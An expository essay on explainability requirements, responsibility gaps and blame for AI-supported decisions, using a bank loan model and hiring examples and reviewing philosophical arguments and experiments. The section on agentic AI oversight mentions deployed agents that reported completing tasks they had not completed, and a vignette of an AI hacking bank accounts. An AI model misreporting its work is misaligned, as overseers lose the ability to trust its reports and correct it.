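The developer has to locate the fault but not repair it. Bohlender and Köhl point out that an engineer given a finished fix may be able to apply it without understanding the bug, so a successful repair would be weaker evidence that the explanation worked.

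The measure can come from the context in which the explanation is given. Chazette and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that tells its passenger about a change of route. They suggest measuring the time between the explanation and the passenger's decision, because the passenger has to understand the reason for the change while the car can still take the exit.

### Checking the explanation and checking the goal

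The test with ten files shows whether officers understand what the formula ignores. Checking whether they rely on the score appropriately takes a second requirement, for example that officers override at least 70% of the refusals that a later review finds mistaken and no more than 5% of the other refusals. Chazette and colleagues likewise separate evaluating the explanations themselves from evaluating their effect on another quality of the system.

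A bank needs both because officers can understand the list and still not meet the goal, for instance if a rule makes overriding difficult. If officers fail the test with the files but still override the refusals they should, something else is serving the goal, perhaps a colleague who reviews every refusal, and the bank may not need the list. Even when both results are good, the bank has to compare these officers with others who never saw the list to show that the list was responsible.

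The list also has to be correct. This should be a separate requirement, because an officer could do well on the test files even if the list is wrong about other applicants. For this model, testers can easily check the list by changing each listed fact and confirming that the score stays the same.

### Writing the requirement well

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) compiled a guideline for wording explainability requirements. They collected candidate properties from the literature, compared them with interviews of three developers, and asked 20 practitioners to rate 21 of them. The practitioners rated most of the properties highly, so the team relied mainly on a second question, which asked each person to pick the five most important.

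The final guideline lists ten properties a requirement should have. Five concern language and overlap a good deal: a requirement should be unambiguous, clear, understandable and readable, and should use defined terms. It should also follow a set structure, avoid value judgements, describe only one thing, contain everything needed to build and check it, and allow an objective test.

Obaidi and colleagues left out correctness, although the practitioners ranked it among the most important properties. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement matches what a stakeholder needs. A requirement could therefore have all ten properties and still specify something the stakeholder doesn't need.

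The team then built a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to draft a requirement from a user's complaint, score it on each property and suggest improvements. Six practitioners wrote three requirements each by hand and then three with the tool. Their average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, or by 23.5%. Eighteen software developers compared the results and saw no significant difference in how well the requirements were written or how much they would help with implementation.

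With six writers, the time saving is very uncertain, and the statistical model's estimates range from nothing to 57%. Everyone also wrote by hand first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The lack of a significant difference in quality doesn't show that the two sets were equally good, since 18 raters could easily miss a moderate difference, and they judged the texts without building anything from them. The writers had the guideline in both conditions, so the experiment tested only the tool, not whether the guideline itself improves requirements. The tool may save a little time without obviously reducing quality, but half a minute is small compared with the time it takes to find out what a stakeholder needs.

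One of the worst-rated requirements from the tool concerned a mathematics app. It called for explanations to make the interface easier to understand, and suggested tooltips and clearer error messages. It did not specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check them, so it was little better than "the system shall be explainable". The complaint it was based on lacked these details too, so a newer language model would have the same problem, though it might write better prose.

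The tool also distinguishes three responses to a user's confusion: replying to the user, adding an explanation to the software, or changing the software so that the question no longer arises. Changing the software may sometimes help more than an explanation. At the bank, for example, an applicant whose better-paid job starts next month might benefit more from a new input for confirmed future income than from a list showing the officer that the formula leaves out such income.

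### Finding out what people need

Asking people directly which explanations they need can produce biased answers. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, describe two biases. People tend to accept a particular explanation when it is offered because it seems to have no downside, although unneeded explanations can add to their mental load. When asked an open question, they have to imagine what they might have wanted.

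Deters and colleagues therefore asked 66 people about moments of uncertainty in software they had recently used, and what they had done at the time. They used the answers to compile 17 kinds of behaviour and 8 kinds of system event that might reveal a need for an explanation. For instance, a user who repeatedly enters a wrong password may need help, whereas a single wrong entry is probably a typing mistake. These signals could supply the trigger that the definition lacks. However, they are based on people's recollections, so developers still have to find out whether they occur when users need an explanation.

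### What explanations help and harm

An explanation can meet its requirement and still harm another quality of the system. To help engineers anticipate this, Chazette and colleagues compiled a catalogue of the qualities that explanations affect. They found 229 papers, 104 by searching selected journals and conference proceedings and 125 by following citations. They also held two workshops. Six philosophers and psychologists discussed the definition of explainability, and seven requirements engineers, nearly all academics, discussed the effects of explanations. The engineers gave their opinions before they saw the findings from the literature.

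The catalogue lists 57 quality aspects. Counting an effect if either the papers or the engineers reported it gives the following totals:

| Effect of explanations | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 36 | Accountability, fairness, debugging, learnability |
| Harmed | 7 | Trade secrets, efficiency, development cost, adaptability |
| Both | 14 | Privacy, security, usability, maintainability |

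Maintainability is in the last row because explanations show developers how a system works, but the software that produces the explanations also needs maintenance. The papers reported both benefits and harms for privacy and security, while the engineers named only harms.

The totals make explanations look better than the evidence warrants. A mark in the catalogue means somebody reported or argued for an effect, but doesn't show how large or common the effect is. The literature search also stopped in March 2020, before chatbots came into wide use. The catalogue works best as a checklist for a team to go through before settling on a design.

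### Conflicts with privacy, secrecy, speed and cost

Explanations may disclose sensitive information. If the bank explained a refusal by describing a similar applicant who got the loan, it might reveal that person's finances. But explanations given to the bank's own developers can help protect privacy, because a developer who learns that an input is correlated with sensitive information can remove that input.

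An explanation weakens security when people use it to game the system. An applicant who knows which postcodes are on the list could give a relative's address. Income is less of a worry because the bank can verify it.

Explanations that look harmless can reveal trade secrets. Suppose the refusal letter contains the applicant's score of 40, the cut-off of 50 and both counterfactuals. An extra 1,667 euros a month would have earned her the missing 10 points, so each hundred euros adds 0.6 points. From the other counterfactual, she can see that her postcode lowered her score by 10 points. If she knows that the formula just adds up these inputs, she needs only the details of one more applicant with a different level of debt to work out the rest. Counterfactuals therefore protect secrets less well than Wachter and colleagues hoped, at least for a formula this simple. A model with hundreds of interacting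 inputs would be much harder to reconstruct.

Explanations also take computing time. SHAP averages over every order in which the inputs can be added, and the number of orders grows from 6 for three inputs to more than 3.6 million for ten, so practical versions rely on shortcuts or estimates. The delay hardly matters if the explanation is sent by letter, but it could matter for a car. People also need time to read an explanation, though a good one may save time by making the decision easier.

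Finally, explanations cost money to build and keep up to date. Chazette and colleagues mention lending software whose explanation module has to be updated whenever the lending rules change. They also note that visual explanations may be lost when software moves to a device that can't display them.

Some of these conflicts disappear once the requirement specifies who the explanation is for. The bank could give the regulator the whole formula in confidence and give applicants only counterfactuals without scores. Other conflicts remain, because an applicant who wants to know whether the list of postcodes is justified needs to see at least part of what the bank wants to hide.

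### Disputed goals and conflicting stakeholders

A goal can also be hard to specify because people disagree about what it means. Chazette and colleagues give the example of usability, which some developers take to mean simplicity and others long-term efficiency. People disagree more about fairness. One person may think the loan model is fair if it doesn't use postcodes that track ethnicity, while another may think it's fair only if it refuses applicants from different ethnic groups at similar rates. Removing the postcode deduction would satisfy the first person but might not satisfy the second, because refusal rates could still differ if the groups have different incomes and debts.

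A team can write each meaning of fairness as a separate requirement and decide which to adopt. Critics can then see which meaning the team chose and hold the system to it, though the dispute over what fairness means remains. The danger is that the team will choose whichever meaning is easiest to measure and present it as fairness.

When stakeholders want incompatible things, Chazette and colleagues recommend a trade-off analysis to compare the goals and set priorities, using the possible conflicts listed in the catalogue. They give no rule for whose goal should win, so the decision probably falls to whoever commissions the system, which here is the bank. It may be made without the people the system affects or anyone who knows the law. At Daimler Truck, Habiba and colleagues found that participants struggled to interpret legal terms and to reconcile transparency with confidentiality, and had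 no legal expert to help them.

It seems reasonable to treat legal duties as fixed limits and to let the bank weigh benefits and drawbacks only within them. Someone should also represent the applicants, who bear the consequences of a secret list but have no say in the design. If the bank decides to keep the list secret anyway, the requirements document should record the decision, who made it and why.

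## What a person must know to be responsible for an AI-supported decision

Many people want AI systems to be explainable so that they can hold someone responsible when a decision goes wrong. They assume that a person who decides with a system's help can be responsible for the decision only if she knows why the system recommended it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of responsibility in question and on what she could find out without an explanation.

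### Senses of responsibility

If the bank's list of postcodes turns out to discriminate against an ethnic group and the refused applicant asks who is responsible, she could mean several things.

The postcode deduction is causally responsible for the applicant's refusal, because without it she would have scored 50. Software can be causally responsible for an outcome even when nobody has done wrong. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as the loan officer's duty to check each file properly, and it applies whether or not anything goes wrong. Legal responsibility determines who must pay compensation or a penalty, and the law can impose it on a company that was not at fault. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise, or who owes the applicant an account of what happened.

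Establishing causal, moral or legal responsibility for an error may not establish the other two. *Diffused responsibility*, which separates the three for systems that support doctors' decisions, notes that an error could come from the training data, the software or the user, and that even the designers may struggle to trace it. If they trace it to the training data, they still have to ask whether anyone should have noticed the problem.

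Lima and colleagues explain that the philosopher David Shoemaker further divides moral responsibility into three kinds. An action is attributable to someone if it reflects her character. She is answerable for it if she can cite her reasons for it, and accountable for it if it is fitting for others to feel anger or gratitude towards her because of the regard she showed them. A loan officer who weighs a file badly is answerable for her poor judgement. If she refuses an applicant without opening the file, she is also accountable, because the applicant has good reason to be angry with her.

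### The responsibility gap

Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that keep learning while in use. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person had some control over what happened and could have known that it might happen. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both conditions to Aristotle. A self-learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since its release. Its makers and operators therefore have less control over it and are less able to predict it, so they may not meet either condition.

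The bank's loan formula leaves no such gap, because somebody chose to deduct 10 points for certain postcodes and could have foreseen whom this would affect. Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that retrains itself every month on new repayment records. If the network starts giving lower scores to applicants from certain streets, nobody will have chosen that rule, and perhaps nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

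In a true responsibility gap, even complete records would not reveal a responsible person. But if the bank has only lost its records of who compiled the postcode list, someone may well be responsible even though nobody can say who.

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) lists philosophers who think true responsibility gaps exist, others who think they exist but can be closed, and others who deny them. Calderonio argues that a machine does nothing until a human activates it, so responsibility leads back to whoever pressed the start button. In one example, robots in a car factory discover that a part is missing and improvise a different design. Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person who started the factory entirely responsible for the result. The argument gives a reason not to blame the robots, but it does not show that this person knew enough to be blameworthy.

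### From responsibility to explanation

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most detailed argument that closing the gap takes explanations. By responsibility they mean accountability in Shoemaker's sense. Their argument has five steps:

1. When the stakes are high, there should be someone whom others can properly hold responsible for a decision.
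2. Often this has to be a human in the loop, meaning a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision.
3. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing.
4. A human in the loop often cannot know this without an explanation of the recommendation.
5. So such systems should often explain their recommendations, and the most suitable explanations give reasons.

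In one example, Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management post. If he rejects April, a Black applicant, because of her race and gender, she can rightly blame him. If a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reasons, there may be no person who excluded her.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons why this would be bad. First, people who can expect blame have an incentive to decide carefully. Second, people built and used the system that wronged April, whereas a natural disaster harmed Berta, so April should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and make amends.

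The incentive argument is the weaker of the two, because fines and damages can make companies careful even if no individual is morally to blame. The argument from justice depends on what April is entitled to. Perhaps it is enough that someone answers for the decision and regrets it. Baum and colleagues think she should also be able to fittingly resent someone, but acknowledge that the question is open.

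In the second step, Baum and colleagues consider whether the system's developers or buyers could be responsible instead. These people could be responsible only indirectly, through an earlier fault such as careless testing. But many people contribute to a system, even a well-tested one can go wrong when unusual features coincide, and the system may be the least biased that anyone could have built. In that last case the developers did nothing wrong, although the system still treats a few applicants unfairly. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions where a human in the loop would do more harm than good. A self-driving car may be safer than any human driver and have no time to hand over control, and the stakes of a film recommendation are too low to justify the effort.

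The third step is a widely discussed condition in moral philosophy. Someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable chain of events, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert may know that he is rejecting April without being able to know that he is discriminating against her. If a trustworthy body has accredited the system, his ignorance isn't his fault.

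If an explanation cites April's race and gender, Herbert knows that following the recommendation would mean judging her on them. If it cites her university, hobbies and postcode, he may recognise a historically Black college and a mainly Black neighbourhood, and check how the system rated similar candidates. Baum and colleagues say that explanations make the knowledge condition easier to meet but don't guarantee that it is met.

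All of this depends on the explanation being faithful. If a post-hoc explanation correctly showed the influence of the university but missed the influence of race, Herbert would still not know about it, and outsiders would be more likely to think he had known.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues then make Herbert's decision harder by having him disagree with the system. He has read the top ten applications himself and places April among the best three because of her relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, useful foreign language and work abroad. The system puts her in the top ten but not in the top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. He knows that the system is accredited but that such systems can have hidden faults.

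The system may be biased against women of colour, in which case he should keep April on the list. Or it may have detected that applicants with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, in which case his own assessment is mistaken. Without an explanation he can't tell which is true, so Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he decides. Even if he wanted to damage the company, he wouldn't know which choice would do it.

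They present this as a dilemma. If Herbert agrees with the system, the recommendation was pointless because he would have made the same decision anyway. If he disagrees with it and has no explanation, he isn't responsible for what he decides.

Both halves of the argument seem too strong. When two fairly independent judges agree, each has more reason to be confident, so a matching recommendation has some value. Herbert can use a disagreement to decide where to look again, even without an explanation. He could ask a colleague to read April's file, or interview her and ask how long she plans to stay. If he has time to do this and doesn't, his ignorance seems like his own fault. He also knows the system might be biased, and people can be blameworthy for knowingly taking a risk with someone else's prospects. The argument is strongest when the decision is due before anyone can gather more evidence.

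### Whether a model has reasons to give

The case for explaining AI outputs by giving reasons, rather than in some other way, starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action. Normative reasons are facts that count for or against an action. Motivating reasons are the considerations someone acts on, whether or not they are true, as when people eat spinach because they wrongly think it is a good source of iron. Baum and colleagues apply the idea of motivating reasons to machines. They count a piece of information as a system's motivating reason if it plays the right part in producing the output, even if the system is not aware of anything.

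If Herbert knows the system's motivating reasons, he can work out what the disagreement is about. It may be about a fact, for instance if he has overestimated April's work experience, or about how a fact should affect the decision. Suppose Herbert and the system both have the information that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also counts it against April as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, whose own morals are doubtful, agrees that the bribe cancels the degree's value but sees a rich and well-connected family as an asset to the company.

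He would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed the university, but not whether the bribe counted against her or only stopped her degree from counting in her favour. He agrees with only one of these ways of treating the bribe. A simple feature attribution has a similar weakness, since it doesn't show that one fact stopped another from counting.

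However, Baum and colleagues name three obstacles to reporting a system's reasons. The system may have learned its task without anything like reasoning, its reasoning may be hidden in the numbers of a neural network, or its reasoning may be too complicated for people to understand. They reply that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify very complex processes. If a system has no reasons, they suggest interpreting its overall behaviour from outside, perhaps with a simpler model that imitates its outputs for similar applicants.

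This reply works better for some purposes than for others. A reconstructed reason such as "people with this profile tend to leave early" can help Herbert even if it isn't how the system reached its ranking, because he can check whether it is true of April. It is much less useful for finding out whether the system discriminated, because even a model that closely imitates the system's outputs may use different inputs. The second purpose matters most to the argument, because only knowing whether the system discriminated bears on whether Herbert is responsible for discriminating.

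### Whether someone is responsible already

If developers and deployers are already responsible, April has someone to turn to even if Herbert isn't well informed. Baum and colleagues may excuse developers too easily. A developer may be unable to foresee that the system will mistreat April, but by now everyone in the field can foresee that a hiring system might discriminate. A company that never tested for this, for example with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, could hardly claim that it didn't know of the risk.

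Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. On this view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because she need not be at fault. The model case is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous for him to say the accident had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain himself, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not control what went wrong.

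Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when another person is also responsible. In April's case, the developers, the company and Herbert would probably all be answerable in this sense, and none of them would need to know how the model works. Kiener explicitly distinguishes answerability from explainability.

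This fits most people's reactions to the lorry driver, but it only partly answers Baum and colleagues. They wanted someone whom April could fittingly resent, and she could not fittingly resent a blameless engineer who sincerely explains what happened. If April can claim only an account and an acknowledgement, their argument for a human in the loop is much weaker. If she can claim more, strict answerability leaves part of the gap open.

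Putting a human in the loop can also leave the nearest operator with more responsibility than is fair, a risk that the argument makes easy to overlook. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Medicine may be heading this way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found thirteen papers that agreed that the clinician remains responsible. Two papers pointed out that vendors, developers and the designers of hospital workflows increasingly influence the decision. Baum and colleagues could reply that this is why the clinician needs an explanation, but an explanation won't help a clinician who has no time to read it or no authority to act on it.

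### Whether a track record is enough

People rely responsibly on many things they can't explain. *Building a house without foundations?* reports interviews with people in 24 countries about AI in intensive care. Most participants thought that evidence of safety and benefit mattered far more than explainability, and pointed out that they didn't understand many of the other technologies in their units. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the view of some writers that accuracy is enough for clinical AI to be used responsibly. Others reply that clinicians have to be able to justify their own judgements.

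Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes provide a non-arbitrary way to settle a disagreement. If the system has been right in 70 of its last 100 disagreements with Herbert, he has a good reason to defer to it. But they argue that both may have equally good records, and that a record is hard to establish in hiring because the company rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

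A good overall record can also conceal the very thing Herbert needs to know. The following figures are invented:

| Applicants they disagreed about | Disagreements | System was right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 90 | 68 | 76% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

If Herbert sees only the last row, he will defer to the system about April, although it is usually wrong about applicants like her. The first row would give him strong grounds for suspicion, even without an explanation of the model. He therefore needs a more detailed record, which an audit can supply if the company holds data on race and gender and has enough cases. When the company lacks either, as it often does, an explanation that mentions a historically Black college may be the only warning he gets.

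So the fourth step of the argument holds only under certain conditions. An explanation is necessary for responsibility when the person can't learn what she needs from a record of results, her own enquiries or someone else's audit. Many decisions about individuals probably meet these conditions, but someone has to check each use.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach the gap through control instead of knowledge. They say people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

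Neither condition requires an explanation of a particular output. A company could test whether its hiring system tracks the reasons that matter by altering CVs. The ranking should change when an applicant's qualifications change and stay the same when only her race does. To meet the tracing condition, the company could appoint someone who knows the system's weaknesses and decides where to use it. Herbert would then not need an explanation of why April was ranked fourth or tenth.

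The approach can therefore cover systems that leave no time for a human decision, though Baum and colleagues admit that they are less optimistic about ensuring responsibility in such cases. Tracing still requires the responsible person to understand the system in general, whereas Herbert has to understand one recommendation. General understanding may not reveal a rare failure, such as when an unusual combination of features puts one applicant at a disadvantage.

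Tracking also has a weakness, because it doesn't always show who is responsible. Everyone has a reason not to discriminate against April, so the system's response to that reason doesn't alone establish whose reasons it is tracking. Baum and colleagues regard their proposal as compatible with meaningful human control, since giving a human decision-maker the system's reasons may be one way to achieve it.

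### How explanations can misplace responsibility

Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can make the problem worse. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to someone's reasons. A system that seems to give reasons for a decision can look like an agent that acted on them, and therefore like something people can blame. It may also seem more capable than an opaque system, and people tend to blame those who could have prevented a harm.

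Explanations can also make the affected person appear to be in control. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have received the loan with an income of 4,667 euros a month, the refusal can look like her own failure to earn more, even though she has no control over the formula and may have little over her income. Lima and colleagues warn that companies could exploit both effects, blaming the algorithm when someone complains and citing the applicant's opportunities to change the outcome when someone proposes regulation. They recommend using interpretable models where possible, recording the human decisions made at every stage of a system's life, and regulating developers strictly.

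This warning is compatible with Baum and colleagues' claim, because the warning is about who appears responsible and their claim is about who is. An explanation could give Herbert the knowledge that makes him responsible and still lead the public to blame the software. People who design explanations for the sake of accountability need to consider both, since complaints, lawsuits and laws depend partly on whom people blame.

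### Experiments on blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments, with 1,153 participants in total, on whether explanations shift blame. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, whom a company's AI system had rejected for a programming job. In different versions, the system gave no explanation, cited her lack of experience, or cited the fact that she was a woman. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved.

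The ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much people blamed the developer, the company or the system. The discriminatory explanation increased blame on the developer and the company. The type of explanation accounted for 17% of the variation in blame on the developer, 8% for the company and a statistically insignificant 1% for the system.

In the second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital whose system wrongly classified a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. A discriminatory explanation had smaller but similar effects for the developer and the hospital, and blame on the system also rose slightly. Whether the patient died mattered most for blame on the hospital. The third experiment did not succeed in changing how autonomous the system seemed. Participants' comments suggested that blame on machines depended mainly on whether people thought it made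 sense to blame a machine.

These results count against a prediction three of the same researchers had made a year earlier, that explanations make systems look blameworthy. They also undermine the hope that explanations will direct blame to the right humans, except when an explanation reveals something scandalous. However, the researchers sized the first experiment to detect medium effects, so it could have missed small ones. Also, the user in these stories was an organisation, and nobody like Herbert read the explanation before deciding. The experiments therefore don't test whether people blame a decision-maker more if he knew why the system made its recommendation.

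Another pair of experiments, with 911 participants in total, found the opposite of the predicted effect. Participants in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* used an app to help them identify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, then read about a person who was poisoned after the app made a mistake. In the first experiment, participants blamed the AI less when the app's recommendations came with explanations. In the second, how much participants blamed each party depended on the obligations they thought it had. The results may differ from those of the hiring study because participants used the app themselves, or because the explanations were longer than a single sentence, but nobody has separated these possibilities.

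Experiments from 2026 have mostly varied the situation instead of the explanation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. In the first round, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. This supports the worry that blaming a machine can hurt the people it harmed, although the study did not involve explanations.

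In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. By contrast, participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money, and they blamed the system more than the user. Both patterns make sense if people blame whoever seems to have chosen the harmful action, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

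### Agents that act without step-by-step approval

Herbert can consider each recommendation before acting on it, but nobody can consider every action of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, if it takes dozens an hour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. During one week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason. Most of them turn out to be requests from students for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would never have approved of this pattern, but it wasn't visible in any single refusal.

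If she had to approve every message, she might as well write them herself, but if she only reviewed the results occasionally, the students would go without supervision in the meantime. Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, stating what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations it has to weigh and when it must ask her. She would then periodically check the agent's records for patterns and revise the agenda.

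They adopt Kiener's strict answerability for the cases that go wrong anyway. Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to foresee, and would say the same of the lorry driver. Kiener replies that they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. The head of the group had this opportunity each time she wrote or revised the agenda. A student can therefore ask her whether the agenda was adequate to her role, even if she couldn't have predicted any particular refusal. She may justify what happened, or concede that it was wrong but excuse it, and she is open to blame only if she can do neither.

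Who has to answer depends on what failed:

| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was inadequate | She forgot to give priority to supervision | The head of the group, who may be at fault |
| Nobody compared the records with the agenda | She never looked at the declined meetings | The head of the group, who may be at fault |
| The system could not take up the agenda, or did not follow it | It declined students despite a clear instruction | The provider |
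| Nothing identifiable | An unforeseeable exchange exposed a confidential draft | The head of the group, without blame |

In this arrangement, the head of the group needs to know what she told the agent to take into account, and afterwards she needs records that let her check whether it did. She doesn't need to know the reason for each action when it happens. Explanations still matter, but mainly for inspection. Baum, Kiener and colleagues add that a million justifications that no human can read would not be enough, and that a student is still owed an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed.

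The account is more realistic about agents than one that requires a human decision at every step, but it places heavy demands on individuals. A busy researcher may write an agenda once, skim the records and believe she is in control, and her employer may be content with the paperwork. Baum, Kiener and colleagues recognise this danger and say that the role requires time and institutional support. They also cite a study of deployed agents, some of which reported completing tasks that they had not completed. The researcher therefore has to check the agent's reports against independent evidence, such as her calendar and the messages it sent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues conclude that people should not yet deploy high-risk systems that don't allow such checks.

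## Tracing an outcome to its causes and measuring each share

People who blame someone for a harm usually assume that something that person did or failed to do helped cause it. After an AI-supported decision goes wrong, an investigator has to work out which of many contributions made a difference. Researchers have proposed precise definitions of a cause and ways to quantify each contribution, but the calculations depend on records of what happened.

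### What counts as a cause

The usual way to test whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It fails when more than one cause was sufficient on its own. Suppose the bank grants a loan only if both the model and the loan officer approve, and both refuse. The bank would still have refused the loan if only one of them had approved, so by the but-for test neither caused the refusal, which can't be right.

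Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define "actual causes", meaning the causes of one particular event, in a way that can deal with such cases. They start from a structural causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on the others. A simple one for the bank would be:

- Score = the loan formula's result for the applicant's income, debt and postcode
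- Model's verdict = refuse if the score is below 50
- Officer's verdict = her own judgement of the file
- Outcome = refusal if either verdict is a refusal

To answer a "what if" question, the analyst replaces one equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it. This is called an intervention. Changing the refused applicant's postcode to an unlisted one raises her score to 50, so the model approves her, but the officer's verdict and the outcome stay the same.

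Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, a factor can be a cause even if the outcome didn't depend on it in the actual circumstances, as long as the outcome would have depended on it if certain other things had been different. The definition limits these changes so that the analyst can't imagine an entirely different chain of events. If the officer had approved, the outcome would have depended on the model's refusal, so the model's refusal is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the officer's. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a later, "modified" version of the definition because it is the simplest to state. This version lets the analyst hold other variables only at their actual values, so the two refusals count as a cause only together.

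Legal scholars have a similar test, Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The model's refusal passes because it was sufficient by itself. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural definition, and also considers a refined definition that accounts for what is normal, since people are quicker to call an unusual event a cause. If loan officers nearly always follow the score, an investigator will probably notice the one override before asking about the score.

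Under all these definitions, the answer depends on the chosen model. The bank's four equations leave out the employee who compiled the postcode list, so nobody using them could conclude that she caused anything. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as a feature. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that it makes judgements of actual causation partly subjective, but denies that causation itself is therefore completely subjective. In a dispute, the parties may first need to argue about which variables to include.

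### Degree of responsibility

Under these definitions, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree:

> degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0.

Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five voters would have to switch sides, making the count 6–5, before any one of the other six votes decided the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the winner gets only six votes, each of those six voters is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1.

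At the bank, the result depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts and on whether the officer makes up her own mind:

| Rule | Officer | Model's degree | Officer's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can refuse alone | Decides independently | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both have to refuse | Decides independently | 1 | 1 |
| Either can refuse alone | Copies the model | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first row, one other verdict has to change before either refusal becomes decisive. In the second, a single approval would have secured the loan, so each refusal was decisive. In the third, the model was decisive because its approval would have led the officer to approve too. The officer was not decisive, because the model would have refused whatever she did. An investigator therefore needs to know whether she saw the score before deciding.

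These degrees need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide compensation. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and in the close election the six winning voters' degrees add up to 6. The degrees also fall as more contributors join in. If the bank added a second automatic check that could refuse applicants on its own, and it also refused this one, the officer's degree would drop from 1/2 to 1/3 although she had done the same thing. An analyst could produce the same drop just by describing the existing model as two components.

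Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected given what she knew. Suppose the officer and the model can each refuse an applicant alone, and the officer refuses one without looking at the model's score. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the model has refused too, in which case her degree of responsibility is 1/2, and a 20% chance that it has approved, in which case it is 1. Her degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. "Blame" is a technical term here, and the calculation doesn't take into account whether the refusal was wrong or whether she should have looked at the score.

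### How much the human contributed

The degree of responsibility is also a poor guide to whose information led to a decision. This matters when a person overrules a system that turns out to be right. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through unauthorised trading, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023) ask in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning, and propose three measures to help answer this.

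The first measure is for repeated decisions. It compares two amounts of uncertainty, both calculated as entropy, the standard measure in information theory:

> average human share = uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the system's data and outputs are known / total uncertainty about the outcome

If officers always follow the score, the score determines the outcome, so the human share is 0. If the score has no bearing on the outcome, the human share is 1. Suppose the model refuses half of all applicants, and officers overrule one in ten of its refusals and one in ten of its approvals. The total uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit, and about 0.47 bits remain once the model's decision is known, so the officers' share is about 47%.

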